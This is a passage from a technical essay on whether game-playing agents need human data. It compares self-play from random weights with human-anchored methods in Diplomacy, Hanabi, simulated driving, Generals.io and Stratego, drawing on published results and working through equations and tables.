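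Even that run would still use human data. Self-play used 663 human-built teams, and the agent also drew on collections of human teams for its first guesses about hidden statistics and about which Pokémon the opponent had brought. The evidence from Metamon's agents has the same gap, since every SyntheticRL dataset included the human games, and the agents that produced the rest of the data had learned from those human games. Foul Play won the ninth-generation event without a clone, but it relied on human usage statistics and a formula written by an expert.

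## Games where human play decides which equilibrium is learned

Pokémon doubles is a two-player zero-sum game, so starting self-play from a clone of human play can affect only how strong the agent becomes and how long it takes to train. In a game with more players, or with shared goals, self-play from random weights could produce an agent that plays well with copies of itself but badly with people.

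### Why zero-sum equilibria are interchangeable

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average. If the two players use policies from different equilibria, both guarantees still hold, so the average result is exactly the value and the mismatch hurts neither player.

In such a game it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds. Human data can save a lot of compute, and it may help an agent win by more against weak opponents, but it isn't needed to choose among the equilibria.

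The argument depends on the players having opposed interests. If they gain by cooperating, each can follow a good equilibrium and both can still do badly, because the two equilibria are incompatible.

### Two equally good conventions

Suppose two players choose A or B without seeing each other's choice, and each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face the same kind of problem, because they must both swerve left or both swerve right. Suppose also that 90% of people choose A. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in calling such a habit a convention, a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour that settles a coordination problem with several solutions.

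If a partner chooses A with probability $q$, then A scores $q$ on average and B scores $1-q$. Self-play reinforces whichever choice is already more likely. A network with random weights starts near $q=0.5$, so chance determines which choice is reinforced, and about half of all runs end with both players always choosing B.

| Agent | Score with its own copy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch, settles on A | 1 | 0.9 |
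| Self-play from scratch, settles on B | 1 | 0.1 |
| Clone | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clone, then self-play | 1 | 0.9 |

Both agents trained from scratch score perfectly in self-play, so testing them against copies of themselves would not reveal that one of them fails with people. More compute wouldn't help, since an agent that always chooses B is already at an equilibrium. A real game contains many such choices. With ten independent ones, only one run in 1,024 would match the majority of people on all of them.

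The clone's weights help by starting the learner on the right side of the tipping point, at $q=0.5$. A KL anchor to the clone moves the tipping point itself. By the anchored-policy formula, the learner's best odds of choosing A are given by

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log 9+\frac{2q-1}{\lambda}$$

where 9 is the ratio of people who choose A to people who choose B, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the anchor. At $q=0.5$ the second term vanishes and the learner copies the people, so even a random start moves towards A. With $\lambda=0.1$, the learner moves towards B only if its partner chooses A less than about 36% of the time. Above roughly $\lambda=0.18$, the B equilibrium disappears altogether.

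Without human data, an agent can at least avoid arbitrary choices. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Separate runs of ordinary self-play settle on different levers among the nine, and two strangers who pick among the nine at random earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out.

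Other-Play randomly relabels the game for each player during training, so that a convention based on an arbitrary label stops working. It can't solve the A-or-B game, because the two choices are identical apart from their labels, and only information about people shows that A is the one to choose.

### DORA in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Everyone sees the board, but all players write their orders at the same time, which makes it a game of imperfect information. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. A unit can support another player's move, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the move that player ordered. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to guess each other's intentions from the moves.

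If nobody wins outright, the players split the score in proportion to the square of their number of centres. Equally skilled players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games or shaped rewards. A turn can offer more than $10^{20}$ legal actions, so random exploration is hopeless. In one position they describe, exactly two actions would save Austria, and a random player finds one of them about once in a million tries. DORA chooses an action as follows:

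1. A proposal network suggests candidate actions for each player.
2. A value network scores the position that each combination of candidates leads to, and an algorithm called regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium of this one-turn game.
3. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in its best candidates and looks for a variant that beats the equilibrium. If it finds one, it adds the variant to the candidates and solves again. This is double oracle, applied to actions instead of whole policies.

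The value network then trains towards the equilibrium's value, and the proposal network towards its choice of actions.

"No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" first tests DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum but still has a huge number of actions. DORA learned without human data and beat top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. However, an agent trained to exploit DORA, starting from DORA's own networks, won 90.5% of its games against it.

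In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. DipNet, from Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. The last row is an agent trained by DORA's basic method, but starting from networks that had learned from human games:

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
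|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| DORA's method, human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share among SearchBots and less than half as much as SearchBot did among DipNets. Weakness alone can't explain this, because a SearchBot playing against six weak DORAs would have done well, and it scored only 1.1%. A second DORA was trained with the same method and budget but a different random seed. One copy of either DORA scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. As in the A-or-B game, separate self-play runs can learn strategies that do badly against each other.

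The agent with the human start did far better among human-like agents, but it had other help too. It did best when its candidate actions came from the original human-trained network throughout self-play, which limited it to moves that network proposed. Its training was also stopped early.

### piKL, search with a human anchor

Self-play can move an agent away from human conventions even when it starts from a clone. Paquette and colleagues trained their clone further through self-play, and the resulting agent was stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitate people. One likely reason is that a convention can change in small steps. If people rarely use a certain support order, it has no settled meaning, so two copies of the learner can give it a private one with almost no loss of reward. They can then use it more often because it works between them.

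Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put the human anchor into the search that chooses each move. In their method, piKL, every player $i$ in a simulated turn maximises its expected result minus a KL penalty for moving away from the clone, $\tau_i$. The search repeats the turn many times. In round $t$, each player chooses its moves with probabilities

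$$\pi_i^t(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right)$$

Here $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average result that move $a$ would have earned in the earlier rounds, and $\kappa$ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on. Once $\kappa$ is negligible, this is the anchored policy, which is proportional to the clone's probabilities multiplied by $e^{Q/\lambda}$. The search converges to an equilibrium in which no player can gain by changing policy, after counting the penalty for departing from human play.

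In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and played much better. Jacob and colleagues found a similar result in chess and Go, where ordinary tree search guided by a clone already acts like a KL penalty for departing from the clone. A chess clone of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search raised this to as much as 54.3%, and some search settings both predicted human moves better than the clone and beat it in more than 90% of games. Weakening the penalty further lowered accuracy to 52.4%, below the clone's.

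### Diplodocus and its human tournament

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined piKL with DORA's training loop to make an agent called Diplodocus. They also changed the anchor's weight, $\lambda$. The search now draws it separately for each player in each round, from a set of values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$, because people differ in how closely they follow convention.

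Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, an improvement of 0.001 in a move's expected score raises its odds by only 1%, while with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ it multiplies the odds by about 22,000. After the first turn, Diplodocus plays with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ but models the other players as a mixture of all the types. It hardly imitates people in its own choices, so the human data affects its play mostly through its predictions of what the others will do. On the first turn, where there are many reasonable openings, it keeps closer to human play.

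To build Diplodocus, researchers trained a clone on about 46,000 human games from webdiplomacy.net, copied its policy and value networks into the learner, and kept the clone as a fixed anchor throughout self-play. They trained two versions with different values of $\lambda$. Diplodocus-Low used $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$, and Diplodocus-High used $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$.

The researchers measured each agent's average score in games against a mixed population of earlier agents, most of them built on clones:

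| Agent | Starting point | Human data during self-play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Clone | KL anchor | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Clone | KL anchor | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Clone | Candidate moves from the clone | 20% |
| BRBot | Clone | The other six players are clones | 18% |
| DNVI | Clone | None | 15% |
| DORA | Random weights | None | 13% |

The standard error is about 1 percentage point. Starting from the cloned policy made little difference on its own (15% compared with 13%), while the agents that also had an anchor scored about twice as much. The anchored agents also use a different equilibrium solver, which may explain part of the gap. But in a separate comparison where every agent used the same search at test time, DNVI and DORA drifted away from human play as training went on, and both did far worse than Diplodocus-High against six human-like opponents.

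The tournament had 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. The organisers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, and paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to collude. Each agent played 50 games:

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least 5 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
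| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors of 3 to 4 points are small enough to distinguish both versions of Diplodocus from DORA, but not from BRBot or the best human players, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, though one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". Another wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do".

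DORA had beaten top players in the two-player game, but when it had to find allies it was about as good as an average participant, since its 13% is close to an equal share.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can spend one of a limited number of hint tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Hints carry little literal information, and good teams convey much more through convention.

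Self-play can produce conventions that people are unlikely to guess. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play their leftmost card, whatever its colour. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports that, even in a tiny version of Hanabi, 30 self-play runs of the same algorithm settled on different conventions, and agents with different conventions failed when paired.

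Hu, Lerer and colleagues report that Other-Play agents, which are trained to avoid arbitrary conventions, scored higher than ordinary self-play agents with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. Agents that learn from human games do better still. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that most Hanabi agents built without human data score around 16 points when their partner is a clone of human players, while agents trained with the clone score around 23.

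The simplest way to use the clone is to train a best response to it, with the clone as a fixed partner. Such an agent can learn to exploit the clone's mistakes, for instance by making odd moves to which the clone happens to reply well and a person would not. Hu, Wu and colleagues therefore used the human data in three steps, which they call piKL3:

1. They cloned 235,000 two-player games from an online platform. Search anchored to the clone then produced 250,000 better games, with anchors of different weights standing for players of different skill, and a new network learned from those games. The clone scored 19.7 with itself, and the new human model scored between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on the weight.
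2. They trained a best response to this model by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move. The agent picks the move with the highest $Q(a)+0.1\log\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)$. A move that people make a hundred times less often than another has to be worth about 0.46 points more to be chosen.
3. During play, the agent searches again, with a strong anchor to its own trained policy, to catch disastrous moves in positions it has never seen.

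The clone is both a partner and an anchor here. In a test with 56 people of mixed ability who had never met their partner, piKL3 averaged 17.2 points, the simple best response 16.7, and human experts 14.5. These averages count games in which the team lost all its lives as 0. The difference between the two agents is well within the error, and the experts' deficit relative to piKL3 is less than twice its standard error.

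The experts scored 23.1 with expert partners, much better than either agent; piKL3 scored 19.3. Experts share conventions they worked out on forums. The clone learned the habits of a different population, because its data came from another site with a wider range of players and fewer experts. In a second test, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the simple best response. The difference is suggestive (p = 0.097).

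The convention can come from a written description instead of recorded games. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), Hanabi agents were trained to follow a strategy stated in words, and people coordinated with them much better when they knew the instruction. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the task is to write a Hanabi policy from a written set of human conventions, for use with other policies written from the same text. According to the instructions, the policy with the best self-play score may not be the best partner.

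### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving has the same structure, because road users have their own destinations but need shared expectations about who yields. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play with PPO. Each driver saw only its surroundings, and its only rewards were +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Without human data, the drivers learned to go very fast and squeeze through narrow gaps, which works when everyone else does the same.

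The researchers then cloned 30 minutes of human driving, taken from 200 nine-second recordings in a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo. They froze the clone and penalised the learner's KL divergence from it, with a weight of 0.075, in the positions the learner visited. The learner started from random weights and trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

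The human data therefore serves only as an anchor. The clone's weights could not have initialised the learner without changes, because the clone has no memory and the learner has a recurrent layer. As in the A-or-B game, an anchor was enough to steer a randomly initialised learner towards human conventions.

To test the drivers, Cornelisse and colleagues placed each one among cars that repeated recorded human journeys. The table gives results on 10,000 unseen scenes:

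| | No human data | Anchor from 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions the driver caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with no collision and without leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

With the anchor, the driver caused two thirds fewer collisions, and those it still caused were less severe. But it also left the road more often, so its overall success rate was the same as without the anchor. An imitation model trained on the whole dataset, 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. More human data didn't clearly help the anchored driver. The rate was 0.6% with an anchor trained on 3 hours of driving and 0.8% with one trained on 30 hours, though with only 10 minutes the total collision rate rose to 3.9%.

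The figure of 30 minutes also leaves out the human data used to build the self-play scenes, which took their roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings. Having many scenes mattered a great deal. With the same anchor but only 10 scenes to practise on, the driver caused collisions in 14% of the tests. The recorded cars in the test can't react to the learner, whereas real drivers might adapt to its habits or be surprised by them. Cornelisse and colleagues list the transfer to real roads as an open question.

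### Does an anchor to human play cap strength?

The objection to tying an agent to human play is that it can't become much better than people. This has some support, since the anchor's bias towards the clone held back TStarBot-X in StarCraft II. The effect shows directly in the Hanabi models, whose self-play score rose from 21.8 to 22.7 as the weight of the anchor fell from 10 to 1.

The anchored agents all performed far better than their anchors. The driving clone reached its goal safely in only 37% of the recorded scenes, while the learner anchored to it did so in 97%. In Hanabi, the anchored human models scored two to three points higher than the clone. A clone of many people gives some probability to most sensible moves, so a weak anchor rules out little except moves that almost nobody makes, and the learner can still stop making common mistakes. Diplodocus loosens the constraint further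 by applying the strong anchor to its model of the other players and a very weak one to itself. Its two versions scored within a point of each other, both against other agents and against people, although one was trained with a much looser anchor than the other.

The objection also assumes that an agent is equally strong whoever it plays with. In a game with six copies of DORA, DORA's style is strong and SearchBot is nearly helpless, but among people DORA is average. An anchor that rules out DORA's conventions therefore gives up only points that were available in games with DORA.

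That defence doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent can't make a good policy fail by following a different convention. In those games, any lasting pull towards human habits only weakens the policy, and the programs that mastered Generals.io and Stratego from random weights had no such pull. The defence also doesn't apply when the designers control every player. A team of identical Hanabi agents can use any conventions, and human ones would only hold it back.

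The tests with people also do not show how high the cap is. Diplodocus was level with the best participants in its tournament, within a wide margin of error, and piKL3 was a weaker partner for experts than other experts were. Neither experiment varied the anchor's weight widely enough, with enough human games, to find the point where the anchor hurts performance more than it helps.

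## Self-play from random initialisation with much more compute

Generals.io is a two-player zero-sum game, so human conventions have no special value in it. A 2025 agent began as a clone of human play and reached the top 25 of the public ladder. A 2026 agent by the same lead author began with random weights, used far more compute and finished first. Human demonstrations therefore aren't necessary in this game, but so much else changed between the two projects that comparing them reveals little about how much cloning helped.

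### The 2025 agent, stage by stage

Straka and Schmid improved their clone in three stages. They ran plain PPO self-play, then added the shaped reward for land, troops and castles, then trained against a small pool of earlier versions. Each pair of agents played 2,000 games. The table gives the row agent's win rate, with a margin of about 2 points:

| | Against the clone | Against clone plus self-play | Against the shaped agent |
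|---|---|---|---|
| Clone plus self-play | 68.8% | – | – |
| With shaped reward | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| With shaped reward and pool | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

Each agent beat its predecessor about 70% of the time. If those gains added up as Elo ratings do, the last agent would beat the clone in 93% of games. It won 73.6%, no more than the agent trained without the pool. Some of the progress at each stage therefore probably came from learning to exploit the previous agent's habits. Luck in the random maps can't explain the shortfall, because the 2026 agent won 22 of its 23 games against the final 2025 agent.

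In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka calls the all-out attacking style that came from plain self-play a local optimum. Attacking works well enough that small departures from it look worse, so training keeps returning to it. The agent still rose from about 150th to about 100th on the ladder with this style. With the shaped reward, the agent took much more territory and sometimes invested in a castle, which it never did without shaping.

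The pool held the three most recent versions, and each always played its most probable move. When Straka and Schmid instead sampled these opponents' moves from their policies, the learner concentrated on punishing their occasional random mistakes. Once a new version won 45% of its games against the pool, it replaced the oldest one. The threshold is below half because the learner still sampled its moves from its policy.

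The best agent trained for 36 hours on one H100 GPU. It won 54.8% of 529 games against the hand-written bot Human.exe, but only about 10% against players in the top five. In a few games it marched into dead ends between mountains, or kept capturing castles while the opponent attacked it.

### The 2026 agent

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler training method. The current network plays both sides, the update uses both players' moves, and the only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The method uses no human games, reward shaping or opponent pool. A transformer with 15.4 million weights replaced the convolutional network and trained for seven days on four H200 graphics processors.

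The simulator now runs on the GPU alongside the network. With random moves, it plays 42.8 million turns per second on one H200, compared with 8,800 for the old simulator on a 64-thread CPU.

A faster simulator doesn't by itself solve the problem of sparse rewards. On an official map the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and the researchers found that training at that distance from a random start was ineffective because the learner hardly ever captured the enemy general. They therefore placed the generals closer together at first and moved them apart in five stages:

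| Stage | Steps between the generals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 | 17–28 |

The learner moves to the next stage when it wins at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moves at random. As in the earlier 15-move example, the odds compound. A random player that makes each suitable move with probability one in twenty completes a three-move approach about once in 8,000 attempts, and a 17-move approach about once in $10^{22}$. The curriculum makes the first wins frequent enough to learn from, as the clone did in 2025. The paper gives no results for a run without the curriculum.

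Like starts from saved positions, the early stages can teach false beliefs, in this case that the enemy general is always nearby. The last stage uses the official distances, so the learner can correct them. One part of the trained network seems to track the hidden general, although the network never saw a human search for one. After the two armies have met but before the general is visible, this part's attention peaks on the correct three-by-three block of cells in 32% of turns and within one block of it in 79%, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guesses.

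Two additions that need little compute also helped. The deployed agent uses a running average of the network's weights, which was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest weights at the end of training. The learner trains on only the quarter of moves whose advantage estimates are furthest from zero. Many games are decided long before they end, and the learner gains almost nothing from moves in those positions. Over 24 hours, runs that skipped such moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that used every move.

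The agent played on the public ladder for two months with its weights fixed, and it was first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. The records below for the two best humans include a few later games:

| Opponent | Wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever | 189–67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating | 32–18 | 64% |
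| All humans rated 100 or above | 110–48 | 70% |
| Human.exe | 13–0 | 100% |
| The 2025 agent | 22–1 | 96% |

A connection failure caused the one loss to the 2025 agent. The researchers didn't train an exploiter against the new agent, so these records are the main evidence of its robustness. They are fairly good evidence, because Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for a weakness in an opponent that never changed. Other developers have since built on the released code, and Straka reports that the agent later slipped to second place.

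### Whether shaping still helped

To measure how much reward shaping speeds up learning, the researchers trained four agents with a shaped reward and four on wins and losses alone, using smaller boards and one graphics processor per run. After 24 hours the shaped-reward agents led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours they led by about 90 points and won 65%. By then two of the four pairs were level, while in the other two the shaped-reward agent led by 152 and 219 points.

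Straka's walkthrough reports the opposite, that the shaped agent learns more slowly at first and later becomes unstable. The paper's result is more reliable because it comes from a controlled test with four seeds and a full tournament between the saved agents. It suggests that shaping mostly saves time. The final agent trained on about 15 times as many turns as these runs, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow further at that scale, though they haven't tested this.

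The advantage of starting from a clone might shrink in the same way, but the experiment is only an analogy, because reward shaping changes the reward throughout training while cloning changes only the initial policy.

### Counting the experience

The walkthrough reports 143 million samples for the 2025 agent and 260 billion timesteps for the 2026 agent, which would be 1,800 times as many. The second figure doesn't match the settings in the paper. Each round of training collected 512 turns from each of 512 games on each of four processors, and the deployed weights come from round 38,000:

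$$4\times512\times512\times38{,}000\approx 40\text{ billion turns}$$

A turn is half a second of real play, in which each player can make one move. Counting both players gives 80 billion moves, of which the learner trained on about 20 billion, and neither figure matches 260 billion.

The 2025 agent learned only from its own moves, since its opponents were frozen, so its 143 million samples probably correspond to about 143 million turns. On that basis, the 2026 agent played roughly 280 times as many turns.

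| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clone from 16,320 human games | Random weights |
| Network | Convolutional, with most layers frozen after cloning | Transformer, all layers trained |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss |
| Opponents | Three earlier versions | Current policy |
| Turns played | About 143 million | About 40 billion |
| Processor-hours | 36 | 672 |
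| Turns per second in training | About 1,100 | About 66,000 |
| Best place on the ladder | Top 25 | 1st |

The second agent used 19 times as many processor-hours and played about 15 times as many turns per processor-hour, which together account for the increase in turns. The simulator's top speed of 42.8 million turns per second is a poor guide to the speed of training, because once the simulator was fast, nearly all the time went on choosing moves and updating the network.

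Every row of the table changed between the two projects, so the jump from the top 25 to first place can't be credited to any single change, and it isn't evidence that the clone held the 2025 agent back. The 2026 paper lists the compute used for 32 training runs and describes none of them as starting from a clone, and Straka and Schmid reported no run from random weights on the 2025 budget, so neither budget has reported results for both starting points.

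Straka regards the clone as a workaround for a slow simulator, which became unnecessary once games could be simulated quickly. The evidence fits this view but doesn't test it. A test would need only modest compute. Each run in the shaping experiment took about 48 processor-hours, so four runs from a cloned transformer on the same boards would take about 190, plus a few hours to train the clone. They would show whether a cloned start still helps after 2.6 billion turns.

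### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, and an opponent learns a piece's rank only when that piece fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Two programs have reached a high level of play starting from random weights, using very different amounts of compute.

DeepMind's DeepNash was the first of these systems, in 2022. It won 42 of 50 counted games on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and Google DeepMind (2022) announced that it ranked in the site's all-time top three. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, dispute how much this shows. Most players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration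 games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

Sokota and colleagues built the second program, Ataraxos, and described it in *Nature* in 2026. They tested it over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks for the match and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

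| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Moves used for learning | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The DeepNash cost is an estimate based on one developer's recollection of how long training took. Even so, better methods must explain much of the large cost gap between DeepNash and Ataraxos, since Ataraxos was stronger after about a thirtieth as many games. A university group could therefore afford "much more compute" than the 2025 Generals.io agent used.

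Ataraxos trains one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both learn by a policy gradient with PPO's clipping, and the move network also has two KL penalties. The first keeps each update close to the policy that played the latest games. The second pulls the network towards a reference policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The weight of the second penalty falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over training, so the learner explores widely at first and becomes more decisive as its play improves. The learning rate falls as well, because large updates with little regularisation bring back the cycles of plain self-play.

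After training, Ataraxos adds a search. A third network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each legal move against those predictions. The search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but it needs a penalty for departing from the trained move network. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the network without search. The penalty has the same form as the human anchor in piKL, but its reference is a policy that the program learned by itself.

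### What stood in for demonstrations

OpenAI Five and DouZero are earlier examples of learning without human games. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game between teams of five with much of the map hidden. According to the 2026 Generals.io paper, OpenAI Five learned by PPO against its current policy and a pool of past versions, with a dense, hand-written reward.

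DouZero (2021) learned *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Every deal ends with someone emptying their hand, so even random play produces a result, and deals are short and take little compute to simulate. DouZero needed neither reward shaping nor a curriculum. Later systems have surpassed it. In tests by Sokota and colleagues, it lost to the *dou dizhu* version of Ataraxos by 0.35 points per deal.

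| Program | What made learning from random play possible |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dense hand-designed reward, very long training |
| DouZero | Short deals that always end in a result |
| DeepNash | Billions of games, and a reference policy that moves in stages |
| Ataraxos | Fast simulator, fading pull towards random play |
| 2026 Generals.io agent | Fast simulator, generals that start close together |

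Most of these systems still use human knowledge in other ways. A shaped reward reflects its designer's opinion of what is valuable. Ataraxos has no shaped reward, but its inputs record whether each piece has threatened, fled from or protected another, clues people use to guess a piece's rank. The Generals.io curriculum requires only the knowledge that nearby generals are easier to capture.

### Can a copied start do harm?

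Starting from a clone may keep the learner near human styles when better ones exist. Ataraxos plays in ways that such a learner could miss. Strong players noticed that it often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and places valuable pieces near the front. It tries some bluffs that people think are far too risky and rarely uses others that they like. A clone of expert players would make many of these choices only occasionally.

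How serious this is depends on the training budget. Suppose a clone chooses a good arrangement once in 10,000 games. In a run as long as Ataraxos's, the two sides would try it more than 30,000 times even if its probability never rose. In a run of 100,000 games they would try it about 20 times, and a few bad results could make the policy stop choosing it. An arrangement that the clone chooses once in a billion games would probably be lost in either run.

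A clone may also start with too little randomness. Sokota and colleagues compare the randomness of a policy to an "energy reserve". When they reduced the pull towards random play too quickly, the program improved fast, then lost its capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit. A clone of consistent players has little randomness from the start. This is a reason to expect trouble when long self-play begins from a clone, but nobody has tested it in Stratego.

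The 2025 Generals.io agent gives little support to the worry that starting from a clone ties an agent to human styles. Straka and Schmid report that it dodged and sidestepped in ways they had not seen even from the best players, so the clone did not prevent new tactics. Its main fault, constant attacking, arose as self-play moved it away from the variety of human play. The frozen layers could have limited it, but that would be a drawback of freezing rather than of starting from a clone.

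### What happens to the starting point in the limit

A clone can supply the initial weights, a permanent anchor, or both, and regularised learning treats the two uses very differently. The update that Ataraxos applies in its search, and approximates with gradient steps in training, has the form

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big(e^{Q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(a)^{\beta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

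where $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\rho$ the reference policy, $Q(a)$ the value of move $a$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the weights of the two KL penalties. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(a)=\frac{Q(a)+\alpha\log\rho(a)+\beta\log\pi_t(a)}{\alpha+\beta}+\text{constant}$$

Each update keeps a share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the previous policy's log-probabilities, which is 91% in the search, where $\alpha$ is 0.002 and $\beta$ is 0.02. If the program repeated that update with fixed values, the starting policy's share would be less than 1% after 50 repetitions. The policy would settle at $\pi(a)\propto\rho(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, the anchored policy from earlier, which doesn't depend on the starting policy. So the clone's influence lasts if it is used as $\rho$ but disappears if it is used only as $\pi_0$.

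In a real game the values change as the opponent changes, so this argument alone isn't a proof. Magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm behind the update, has a proof, which Straka summarises as showing convergence to a quantal response equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. For a fixed reference and penalty, that equilibrium doesn't depend on the initial policy, provided the initial policy gives every move some probability. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

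DeepNash removes the influence of its reference in another way, by moving it. As Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains, each stage discourages the learner from straying far from a reference policy, training converges on a solution to that modified game, and the solution is then used to modify the game for the next stage. The effect is visible in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first reference is the clone that plays rock half the time, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5 throughout. Solving each stage exactly gives:

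| Stage | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Stage 1 is the same as permanent anchoring to the clone, but permanent anchoring would stop there. With a moving reference, the policy spirals in towards playing each move one third of the time and loses the clone's bias towards rock.

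### Finite budgets

These results assume exact values and an update in every information set. In practice, a learner updates only the information sets it visits, and its starting policy determines which ones it visits, so the starting point can still matter with finite compute.

In the Generals.io experiments, agents trained from random initialisation also sometimes took many hours to begin learning. In the test of the filter that drops uninformative moves, five runs used the final agent's filter settings and differed only in random seed. Three learned quickly. The other two stayed on an early plateau for about 16 and 20 hours of a 24-hour run, and one of them finished weaker than every run without the filter.

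The slowest run took about 2 billion turns to leave the plateau. At the 2025 agent's average speed, that many turns would take three weeks, 14 times as long as that agent's whole training run. On the four processors that trained the 2026 agent, they would take a little over eight hours of a seven-day run.
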